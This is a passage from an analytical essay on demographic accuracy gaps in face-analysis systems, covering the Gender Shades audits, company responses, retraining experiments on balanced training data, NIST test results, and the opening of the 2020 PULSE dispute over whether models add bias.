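The new benchmark used official portraits of members of the national parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six parliaments ranked high for their share of women. Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin-cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The researchers preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each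 covers a wide range of appearances. They admit that the scale is coarse and skewed, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as White. They judged gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two labels because the products did.

This design gives a sharp contrast in skin type but ties skin type closely to geography. About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned parliamentarians sat in African parliaments, and about 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned ones sat in Nordic parliaments. Hairstyles, facial structure and photographers also differ between the African and Nordic countries, so a gap in accuracy between the two groups could come from any of these.

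### The error rates

The audit took place in April and May 2017. These are the shares of each group that each product mislabelled:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. Companies that published only the last column could have advertised accuracies of 88% to 94%.

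The error rates in the table above should be read as the share of each group that a classifier mislabelled, although the paper defines error rate as 1 minus the positive predictive value (PPV). For women, that definition would give the share of people labelled female who are really men. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes about men in the South African portraits, so its error rate for women there would be 0% by that definition. The paper instead reports 23.8% for darker South African women, which is the share of them whom the classifier labelled male.

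Face++ did best on darker men, with an error rate of 0.7% against 0.8% for lighter men, although these rates represent only about two and three mislabelled men. A shortage of dark faces in the training data could produce this result, even though one might expect it to harm both sexes. The software has only two possible answers, so a classifier that leans towards "male" when a face is unfamiliar will get most men right and many women wrong. Face++ did handle darker faces worse when the rates for the two sexes are averaged, with an error rate of 17.6%, against 3.4% for lighter faces. A different threshold would have shifted some errors from women to men, but Buolamwini and Gebru objected that the companies had picked the thresholds themselves and gave customers no way to adjust them.

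### The South African portraits

The Nordic portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones, and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, so the gap might have come from the photographs. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone. Its portraits were consistent and comparable in resolution to the European ones, and its parliament had the widest range of skin types.

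| South Africa only | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 36.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 33.1% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The pattern is much the same as in the full benchmark, and the two researchers concluded that differences between the countries' photographs did not fully explain it. The check is a good one, but only about 27 of the 437 South Africans were lighter women. A product with a true error rate of 10% would make no mistakes on 27 faces about 6% of the time. Even 10%, though, is far below the error rates for darker women.

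Comparing people within one parliament has a more basic limit, because one photographer using one camera can still expose two faces differently. Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings often suit lighter skin. The comparison also does not separate skin colour from other ways in which Black and white South Africans may differ in appearance.

### Underrepresentation as a hypothesis

Buolamwini and Gebru measured error rates and the make-up of benchmarks, but they did not see the training data, which the companies' documentation did not describe. Underrepresentation in that data was therefore a hypothesis about these three products, although a reasonable one. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* that popular public training sets such as CelebA consist of photographs of celebrities and are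 skewed towards light skin. The skew in IJB-A and Adience is weaker evidence, because both are benchmarks rather than training sets.

The two researchers also wrote that darker skin alone might not be responsible, and that it might be associated with facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were less common in the training data. This is still a training-data explanation, but its practical consequences are different, because a company could collect equal numbers of dark and light faces and still have too few women with, say, short hair. Camera exposure is a different kind of cause, because a badly exposed photograph has lost information, and more training examples can only partly make up for that.

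Later writers have often failed to distinguish the accuracy gap the audit measured from the hypothesis about its cause. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, describes the audit's result as a failure "rooted in training data imbalance and evaluation practices". *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) is more accurate and lists among the audit's limitations that it did not investigate causes.

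### The second audit

The two researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, two months before publication. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, then at the University of Toronto, tested the same three products again on the same benchmark and added two more, from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face-recognition company. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found large improvements in the products that the first audit had named:

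| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

Microsoft's classifier at first mislabelled a fifth of the darker women, but later mislabelled almost none of them using the same portraits. The images must therefore have been good enough to classify nearly all of these women correctly. In Chen, Johansson and Sontag's terms, very little of Microsoft's original gap can have been noise.

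These results are less decisive about training data. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all published statements that stressed the importance of data, and IBM later assembled a large face dataset. But none of the companies disclosed what data it had added or whether it had also changed its algorithms or training methods. A change of threshold could also have reduced errors for women while increasing them for men, but it couldn't account for all of the improvement, because overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points.

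The improvement may also be partly specific to this benchmark. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the companies the images, but anyone could rebuild the set from the description in the first paper, and IBM did. The extent to which publicity caused the changes is also uncertain. The two products that the first paper had not named did much worse in 2018 than Microsoft's and Face++'s, which suggests that being named mattered, but there are no earlier figures for either.

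IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, compared with the auditors' 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. ITIF (2019), a technology think tank in Washington, argued that ignoring confidence had significantly skewed the audit. IBM's figure is relevant to a customer who can discard uncertain answers, provided they also know how many darker women would be left without an answer, and the auditors' figure is relevant to a customer who needs a label for every face. IBM's classifier could also be wrong with high confidence. Muthukumar and colleagues, who were mostly at IBM, found that it gave some darker women scores above 0.9 for "male".

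Both audits left out faces that the software did not detect. If a product misses more dark faces than light ones, as the product that needed the white mask did, these error rates make it look better than it is.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon responded more combatively than the other companies. It was selling Rekognition, its face-analysis service, to police forces, and press coverage of the second audit emphasised this. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, called the paper misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

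His main complaint was that the auditors had tested the wrong tool. Rekognition's gender labels come from a facial-analysis feature, while the police use a separate face-recognition feature with different technology and training data. Buolamwini replied, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that investigators can use gender labels to narrow a search. Her testimony to Congress gives a related example, in which IBM supplied the New York police with tools for searching video by hair colour and skin tone. These are good reasons to care about errors in gender classification, but those errors don't show how often Rekognition would match a face to the wrong person. NIST tested face recognition directly in 2019 and found that, in one-to-one matching,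 many algorithms had false positive rates 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

Wood also objected that the audit did not state a confidence threshold, and said that Amazon told police to use 99%. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a Rekognition customer, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold, and later said that officers treated the results only as leads. Buolamwini said that customers often keep the default settings.

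Amazon also disputed the results. Wood said that the auditors had used a version of Rekognition from before a significant update in November 2018. Amazon's own test of the new version used images of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, a much larger sample than the 271 darker women in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It found no significant difference between the ethnic groups in the accuracy of gender classification. But Amazon gave few details of the images, and Wood's summary did not include separate figures for the women in each group. Buolamwini also asked how many customers had moved to the new version. If the update did close the gap, Amazon's defence implies that the gap was already fixable before the update.

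A group of AI researchers sided with the auditors in an open letter. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reports that the letter accused Amazon of misrepresenting technical details of the work, and that its signatories included Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division.

### Whether skin colour drives the errors

Muthukumar and colleagues tried to find out why IBM's classifier failed. They had hoped to build a classifier that ignored skin colour, which might have reduced the need for diverse training data. Because of the licence on the original benchmark, they collected their own version, with 1,204 parliamentarians from the same countries. IBM's August 2018 classifier mislabelled 17.5% of the darker women in this set, close to the figure in the second audit.

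In their first experiment, they altered the skin colour in each portrait and left everything else alone. One method shifted the brightness of all the skin by the same amount. The other, slower and more realistic-looking, changed the whole distribution of brightness to match a different skin type. The classifier gives each face a score from 0 to 1 for being male. When the researchers lightened the darker women's skin, 87% of the scores changed by no more than 0.1 under the first method, and 77% under the second. Darkening the lighter women's skin caused the classifier to mislabel at most 2 of 296. The team concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect.

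That conclusion is a little too strong for the darker women. The classifier had mislabelled about 35 of the 212, and the realistic method corrected 9 of those labels. On average, lightening also lowered the women's "male" scores by a small but statistically detectable amount. So skin colour may explain up to a quarter of the errors on these women, and the rest must have another cause.

Hair was an obvious candidate, because 29 of the mislabelled darker women had short hair.

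| IBM classifier's accuracy on women | Darker | Lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the darker women in the set, at 72% compared with 46% of the lighter women. But even among women with long hair, there is an accuracy gap between darker and lighter women. The researchers then trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair, and these were still less accurate on darker women. One of them, built on features from IBM's own software, correctly classified about 66% of darker women and 81% of lighter women. The researchers inferred that hair was unimportant. The experiment shows that a gap can arise without hair, but it does not show that IBM's commercial classifier, which was given images that included hair, did not use it. The table suggests that it did.

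For the last experiment, the team trained a simple neural network on 162,768 CelebA photographs because it could not inspect the commercial product. They searched for the smallest part of each portrait that still produced the same label. For women this was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up, and for men the nose and forehead. The researchers suspect that the network had learned what female celebrities look like in photographs. Cheekbones and lips also differ on average between women of European and African descent, so a model trained mostly on women of European descent may do worse on women of African descent. This is the most speculative part of the paper, because it concerns a different classifier and because knowing which features a network uses when it succeeds does not fully explain why it fails.

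Muthukumar and colleagues still recommend training data that is more diverse, in profession, culture and economic status as well as ethnicity, because the women in a set with equal numbers of men and women may still be mostly glamorous. If they are right, underrepresentation remains a possible explanation for the unequal accuracy, but skin type is a poor guide to who is underrepresented.

### Gender classifiers since the audits

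Several companies have since stopped selling gender classification. IBM left the face-analysis market in 2020, and Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature in 2023, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. The League no longer distributes the benchmark's portraits, because European data-protection law now covers many of them, but it has released the products' original outputs. In *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, Ferreira and Valença (2026) reviewed the public documentation of three services and found that Google had removed gender labels from its image-analysis product. They criticised Amazon and Face++ for saying too little about their training data, so outsiders still cannot check whether that data explains unequal accuracy in either product.

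A classifier that did well on the parliamentarians could still do badly on other faces. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) tested gender classifiers on 6,579 professional cricketers from eight teams. Face++'s accuracy differed between men and women by up to 38.5 percentage points among players from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, and by at most 10 points among players from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa. In the 2018 audit, Face++ had mislabelled only 4.1% of darker women. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the cricketers' photographs were small crops and a player's team only roughly indicates skin tone. But the results differ enough to support the worry that the 2018 improvements were partly specific to the benchmark.

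General-purpose AI models can now label faces too. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models that accept text, images and sound, using 120 images of women and 120 of men:

| Share mislabelled | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3n | 0.8% | 1.7% |

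These rates are much lower than in 2017, when the commercial products mislabelled between 10.7% and 21.3% of all women, but the photographs were different. Three of the four models still did worse on women, though the largest difference was six images. The figures also combine women of all skin types, and averages like this hid the problem before 2018. On a second set of images, Phi-4's accuracy fell to 48.8%, about the same as guessing.

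Elobaid also asked the models whether two photographs showed the same person, and the groups ranked differently. Gemini was right 94.5% of the time for both Black women and white men, and 80.1% for Asian women. On the same task, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found larger gaps by ethnicity than by gender.

Some freely available classifiers remain far worse than the products of 2017. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three of them on artificial faces from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. InsightFace correctly labelled 39.5% of the Black women from the older version and 58.5% of those from the newer one, and DeepFace correctly labelled 32.5% and 58.5%. FairFace was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every racial group in the test. The generator probably didn't cause most of the other two classifiers' errors, because FairFace labelled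 nearly all the same faces correctly, but it may have caused some, since an artificial face has no true gender beyond what the prompt asked for. FairFace's developers trained it on a new set of photographs they had assembled, with labels for race, gender and age, so its accuracy fits the data explanation, although the three classifiers may also differ in design.

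## Face models retrained on demographically balanced data

Auditors of commercial gender classifiers could measure an accuracy gap but could not see the training data. Researchers who train their own models can change the data, keep the rest of the system the same, and measure the effect on each group. These experiments, most of them on face recognition, directly test the claim that underrepresentation causes the gap. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review from Kevin Bowyer's group at the University of Notre Dame, quotes earlier researchers who assumed that skewed data was "bound to produce biased models". According to the review, if that were true, training on equal numbers of men and women should eliminate the gender gap or at least greatly reduce it.

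### How a network compares two faces

A face-recognition program finds the face in a photograph, aligns it, and crops the image, often to 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network then turns the crop into a list of numbers, typically 512 of them, known as an embedding. If u and v are the embeddings of two photographs, a common measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

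The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The program reports a match if the score is above the threshold.

The network is trained on many photographs of each of several thousand people. The training program adjusts it until photographs of the same person have similar embeddings and photographs of different people do not. Users will later compare faces of people who were not in the training set, so the network has to learn features that distinguish people in general. Underrepresentation could therefore plausibly reduce accuracy. A network trained on few Black women may not learn the features that distinguish them from one another, and may give two of them embeddings that are too similar.

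Researchers test a network on genuine pairs, two photographs of the same person, and impostor pairs, photographs of two different people. The scores of each kind form a distribution. Genuine pairs that score below the threshold are false negatives, and impostor pairs that score above it are false positives. Researchers often measure how far apart the two distributions are with d-prime, the difference between their averages divided by their typical standard deviation. A network can do badly on a group because the group's genuine scores are too low or because its impostor scores are too high.

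Small shifts in these distributions can greatly change the false positive rate. If impostor scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above their average, about 1 in 32,000 impostor pairs will pass. If another group's impostor scores average half a standard deviation higher, about 1 in 4,300 of its impostor pairs will pass the same threshold, about seven times the rate. The very large ratios reported for false positives can therefore come from modest differences between embeddings.

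### Leaving out or adding a group

In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) used a training set with 7,000 people and about 300,000 images in each of four groups, which the dataset's makers labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained one network on the whole set and four more on versions that each left out one group. The test had 6,000 pairs of images per group, half showing the same person and half showing two different people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

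| Accuracy on pairs (%) | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all four groups | 92.92 | 93.30 | 95.67 | 94.02 |
| Without African faces | 80.25 | 92.33 | 94.88 | 93.15 |
| Without Asian faces | 92.30 | 83.97 | 95.22 | 93.32 |
| Without Caucasian faces | 91.93 | 92.78 | 90.88 | 93.10 |
| Without Indian faces | 92.05 | 92.73 | 95.28 | 90.17 |

When African faces were left out of training, the error rate on pairs of African faces rose from 7.1% to 19.8%. Leaving out a group also made the training set a quarter smaller, but that can't be the main reason for the rise, because accuracy on the remaining groups always fell by less than one percentage point. This is strong evidence that a network needs examples of a group to recognise its members well.

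The experiment is weaker evidence that equal numbers of training faces produce equal accuracy. Leaving a group's faces out of training lowered accuracy by 12.7 points for African pairs but only 3.9 for Indian pairs. The network trained on equal shares of all four groups was still more accurate on Caucasian pairs (95.7%) than on African pairs (92.9%). The network trained without Caucasian faces correctly classified 90.9% of Caucasian pairs, only two points below the balanced network's accuracy on African pairs. Its results were the most even of the five networks, but only because it was less accurate for every group, especially Caucasian people.

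Huber and colleagues also tested two networks that other researchers had trained on CASIA-WebFace, a widely used dataset without ethnic balance. Both were right on about 93% of Caucasian pairs and 85% of African ones. The gap was more than seven points, compared with under three for the network trained on balanced data, though the networks also differed in design and amount of training data.

The three researchers separated each image into low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail, to find out what the networks relied on. They deleted one band at a time and recorded how much the similarity scores changed. In most of the networks, including the one trained on equal shares of each group, low frequencies mattered more for pairs of African faces than for other pairs, and they mattered even more when the training set had no African faces.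 Leaving a group out of the training data therefore seems to change how a network processes that group's faces, but the experiment does not show that relying on low frequencies causes the errors.

In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network on three datasets. They used two existing datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, and combined these with other collections to make a third, BalancedFace, to even out 189 combinations of age, race and gender. The true positive rate here is the share of women labelled female, or of men labelled male.

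| True positive rate | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| Black men | 92.5% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| White women | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| White men | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

The accuracy gap between Black and white women fell from 28 points with UTKFace to about 6 with BalancedFace. Bahiru and colleagues conclude that deliberately balancing data can reduce bias more effectively than many complicated changes to models. But the average of the accuracy rates for Black women and Black men hardly changed across the three networks, at 73.8%, 70.4% and 72.8%. The network trained on UTKFace labelled too many Black faces male. Training on BalancedFace mostly corrected that tendency, which benefits Black women, but it didn't make the network better at distinguishing Black women from Black men. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers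 split each dataset into training and test sets, so the three networks were apparently tested on different photographs.

None of these rates is good by current standards. The network trained on the FairFace photographs did far worse on Black women than the FairFace developers' own classifier did in the 2026 test on artificial faces. Bahiru and colleagues used real photographs in their test, which may well have been harder to classify, but the training dataset evidently does not determine how accurate a classifier will be.

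### NIST's tests and algorithms from different countries

Companies seldom publish their training data, but a developer's location gives some indication of whose faces the data contains. In 2011 P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues used results from a 2006 NIST test to combine eight algorithms from Western countries into one system and five from East Asia into another. At the strict thresholds that security applications need, the Western system was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian system on East Asian faces.

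Those algorithms are older than today's deep networks, but a weaker version of the pattern has persisted. NIST reported in its large 2019 demographic study that algorithms developed in Asia lacked the dramatic difference in false positives between Asian and white faces seen in many others. In the slides *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist who works on the agency's tests, still notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates on Chinese faces.

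This fits the data explanation well. It also counts against the idea that some groups' faces are inherently harder to distinguish, since the difficulty seems to depend on who built the software. But a Chinese company may also use local faces to choose its design and settings, and NIST tests algorithms without access to how they were built, so it can't compare their training sets.

The differences remain large in the newest figures. Grother gives results for one algorithm with a single threshold for everybody. Among men aged 20 to 35, the algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 pairs born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations would produce the difference between Poland and Ghana.

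Searching a gallery makes false positives more likely, because each search compares one face with many. For a gallery of N people and a false positive rate f per comparison, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to N × f when that product is small. Grother illustrates this with a gallery that contains 20,000 people from one group, for whom f is 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, for whom it is 1 in 10 million. If an operator searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the gallery, about 200 people from the smaller group and 8 from the larger one will get a false match. The example assumes that false matches occur only within a group, and some search algorithms do not follow the formula.

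In NIST's search tests, one algorithm returned a false match for 1 in 16 searches with photographs of East Asian women, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Adding more East Asian women to the training set might lower the first figure, but adding more to the gallery, the set of faces being searched, would tend to raise it. An accuracy gap in a search system therefore depends on the make-up of both the training set and the gallery, and the training-data explanation covers only the training set.

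NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, which summarises these tests, says that underrepresentation in training can shift a group's scores and so raise its false positive rate. NIST offers this as a possible cause and has not tested it by retraining any algorithms.

### Equal numbers of men and women

In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), Bowyer's group started with a widely used network whose training set was about 27% female, then trained new networks on equal numbers of men and women. The difference between the sexes in d-prime, a measure of the separation between genuine and impostor scores, shrank on one of the test sets, but women's genuine and impostor scores were still closer together than men's on all of them.

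A larger experiment followed the same year. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 networks, one for every combination of two training sets, three loss functions and seven ratios of men to women. Of the seven versions of each training set, one was the full set and one was the largest possible set with equal numbers. The other five were all the same size as each other and ranged from all women to all men. The researchers measured the share of genuine pairs that each network accepted at a threshold that lets through 1 in 100,000 impostor pairs. These are the results for the most accurate combination of training set and loss function, on photographs taken in controlled conditions:

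| Women in training set | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 99.81% | 97.88% |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 99.78% | 98.58% |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 99.72% | 98.44% |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 99.43% | 98.85% |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | 94.79% | 98.35% |

Raising the share of women in the training data from zero to half reduced the false negative rate for white women from 5.1% to 2.6%, but with equal numbers of men and women, the rate for white men was 0.8%. Networks trained on the largest sets with equal numbers of men and women were more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons across training sets, loss functions and tests.

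The first and last rows of the table allow a stricter test because they compare a network trained only on men with one trained only on women. Each training set had 22,499 people, and the two sets had equal numbers of images. The network trained on men accepted 99.5% of white men's genuine pairs, while the one trained on women accepted 97.7% of white women's. For Black men and women, the figures were 99.8% and 98.4%. Since both networks had the same amount of training data, a shortage of women's photographs relative to men's cannot explain the remaining gap.

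According to the study's abstract, the gap was smallest with more male than female images, but the study's tables and conclusion show the reverse. For the most accurate combination, the gap was smallest with 75% women in all four tests. The correct result supports the data explanation more than the abstract's version does, because a larger share of women's photographs did move the results towards equality. However, an equal share was not enough to produce equal results, and part of the reduction in the gap came from worse results for men.

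Men's photographs also helped networks trained with the best loss function recognise women. The full version of the better training set had 59,563 men and 22,499 women. To equalise the numbers, the researchers discarded about 37,000 men, along with 3,680 people whose sex the labelling software had not determined. With the best loss function, white women's true positive rate fell from 99.39% to 99.09%, and Black women's from 99.70% to 99.59%. This is consistent with Rolf and colleagues' formula, in which one term depends on a group's own examples and another on everyone's. But with a simpler loss function, discarding men improved accuracy for both sexes. Albiero and colleagues ran each of the 42 combinations only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

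### Unequal racial mixes with more even results

In 2021, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues tried a similar experiment on race, with the dataset that Huber and colleagues later used, in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. They trained networks on 89 mixes of the four groups, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person, and measured unevenness by the variance of accuracy across the groups.

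Networks trained on 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of the other three groups had more even accuracy across groups than networks trained on equal shares, with the same average of 75%. Accuracy was most even with a mix of 25% African and 75% Asian faces, which included no Caucasian or Indian faces. Average accuracy was highest with 75% African and 25% Caucasian faces. Most oddly, networks trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces did better on Asian pairs than networks trained only on Asian faces.

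These results are good evidence against equal shares as a general rule, but weaker evidence about which mix is best. With 89 mixes to choose from, a few could beat equal shares by luck, although the general advantage of mixes with many African faces looks more systematic. The networks were also inaccurate, averaging 75% where guessing would score 50%, while Huber and colleagues' network, trained on the whole dataset, reached 94%. When Huber and colleagues left Asian faces out of that larger training set, accuracy on Asian pairs fell by more than nine points, so those faces did help. The 2025 results do confirm the older study's main point, since even the better network had unequal accuracy after training on equal shares.

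### Hair, make-up and photographs

If training on equal numbers of men and women does not give equal accuracy, the test photographs may be part of the reason. The first 2020 study by Bowyer's group compared men and women in images selected to control for make-up, hair over the forehead, head angle and facial expression. Men's genuine and impostor scores were still further apart than women's, so make-up alone does not explain the gap, though it may contribute and some later researchers list it as a cause.

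Hairstyles that cover the cheeks and the sides of the forehead leave a face recognition network less of the face to compare. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) used test images selected so that men and women had similar amounts of face showing. The accuracy gap between men and women largely disappeared, both for a standard network and for one trained on equal numbers of men and women. The network with balanced training was not consistently fairer than the standard one, either before or after the images were matched. The researchers concluded that the quality of the test images mattered more than the quantity of training images.

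Matching left far fewer images, so the estimates are less certain. The photographs also came from controlled settings, and the researchers warn that results may differ for celebrity pictures, which have more make-up and retouching. A defender of the data explanation could add that the experiment shows which photographs cause errors but not whether training could fix them. A network might make fewer errors if its training set had many more partly covered faces. But the balanced training set already had as many women as men, presumably including many women with long hair, and the resulting network's accuracy was no more equal between the two groups. If hair hides the features that distinguish two people, the problem is what Chen and colleagues call noise, and the remedy is a better photograph, though the software is still less reliable for women whose hair covers part of their face.

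Lighting is a more likely explanation for racial gaps than for gender gaps. Huber and colleagues cite earlier work that identified the brightness of the face as a possible cause of lower accuracy for people with darker skin. NIST similarly says that false negatives depend strongly on image quality, which suffers when a photo is poorly exposed or when nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or very short people.

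NIST says that false positives mainly come from anatomical similarity between faces. Poor photographs do not explain most of its false positive results, because it measures them on high-quality portraits taken from the front. Skin colour alone does not seem to be responsible either, since a 2020 study cited by Gwilliam and colleagues found no evidence that darker skin raises the false positive rate. But how similar two faces are to a network depends on which features it has learned to compare, and the low false positive rates of some Chinese algorithms on Chinese faces suggest that training can change that similarity. Outside NIST's portraits, image quality can still make false positives worse. Grother shows that they increase when images have very low resolution or when people turn their heads.

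Grother reports that men are generally easier to recognise than women, except in the teenage years. One algorithm, searching for people whose gallery photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens, missed 22.3% of males and 15.5% of females. An overall shortage of female photographs in training can't easily explain a gap that reverses with age. The reversal could occur because boys' faces change more than girls' as they grow up, or because the training set lacks photographs of the same boys at different ages.

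### What a balanced training set should count

Defenders of the data explanation can reply that these experiments balanced the number of images, and that equal numbers of images need not contain equal amounts of information. In the training set that Gwilliam and colleagues used, Asian and Indian faces took up more of each image than faces in the test set did, while African and Caucasian faces were closer in size to those in the test set. This might be one reason why the Asian training images were less useful. Albiero and colleagues' all-female subsets had more people aged 16 to 29 and fewer aged 50 to 69 than their all-male subsets of equal size.

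Whether a dataset is balanced by people or by images also matters. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each group and 10 images of each person, then added 12,500 images to one group, either five more of each existing person or ten each of 1,250 new people. Adding images of existing people improved accuracy more in all but one comparison. Two datasets with equal numbers of images per group can therefore differ in how useful they are to each group.

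A more basic problem is that the four-group dataset puts every person in exactly one category. Gwilliam and colleagues acknowledge that this category sometimes conflicts with how the person describes themselves. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), Pedro Neto and colleagues proposed treating ethnicity as a continuous quantity, so that a face can belong to several groups to different degrees.

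Suppose a dataset has 100 people labelled A and 100 labelled B, and each person also has weights for how closely they resemble each group. The people labelled A have weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, while those labelled B have weights of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The dataset has equal numbers of each label, but its weights add up to 130 for A and 70 for B. To even out the totals, its makers would have to add people with a high weight for B or remove some with a high weight for A.

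Neto and colleagues trained more than 65 models and found that balancing the training data by continuous weights consistently gave better results than balancing it by label. This is the best available response to the older retraining experiments, because it explains why equal counts could fail and offers a measure that works better. It also makes the older results on race seem weaker as evidence against the data explanation, since a dataset with 7,000 people in each category may never have been balanced by that measure.

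The reply has limits. If the weights come from another trained model, that model may itself be less accurate for some groups. A finer measure of ethnicity is also irrelevant to Albiero and colleagues' finding about men and women, and to faces obscured by hair or bad lighting. Finally, the data explanation risks becoming impossible to refute if its defenders can respond to every gap that remains after balancing by saying that the researchers used the wrong measure of balance. To avoid this, they would have to choose a measure before training and predict how much of the gap balancing by it will remove.

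## The blurred Obama photograph and the dispute over whether models add bias

Researchers who retrain face models on balanced data change the photographs but not the rest of the system. Another option is to keep the data and change the system's design. In June 2020, a blurred photograph of Barack Obama prompted a public dispute over whether changing the design affects bias.

On June 19 a Twitter user called Bomze posted an easy-to-run version of PULSE, a Duke University tool that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. The next day another user gave it a blurred but recognisable photograph of Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that PULSE also produced white faces from pictures of Lucy Liu and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and VentureBeat reports the same for Muhammad Ali.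 Synced (2020) traces the dispute to a tweet by Brad Wyble of Penn State University, who wrote that the Obama image spoke volumes about the dangers of bias in AI.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, answered that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the tool made everyone look white because its network was trained on FlickrFaceHQ, which consists mainly of photographs of white people. Training the same system on faces from Senegal, he said, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She added that people from marginalised communities had been explaining this for some time. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, has preserved much of the exchange.

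LeCun said he had never meant that data was the only cause of bias, and listed five: the data, the features, the architecture of the model, the objective it optimises, and how people deploy it. But he still argued that data was the primary source in modern networks, because they learn their features from raw inputs, whereas engineers used to introduce bias by designing features by hand. He wrote that choosing one standard type of network over another would not make a system intrinsically biased towards certain types of people. He thought the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category appears in training. Maxim Raginsky, another researcher, called the claim about data a bold assertion that needed proof, and Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that equalising the categories is itself an algorithmic choice. Much of the rest of the argument was about LeCun's manner towards Gebru, and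 by the end of the month he had quit Twitter.

### How PULSE finds a face

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that can turn a picture of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, so each input pixel corresponds to 4,096 output pixels. An enormous number of sharp faces shrink to the same blurred picture, so the program looks for any realistic face that does.

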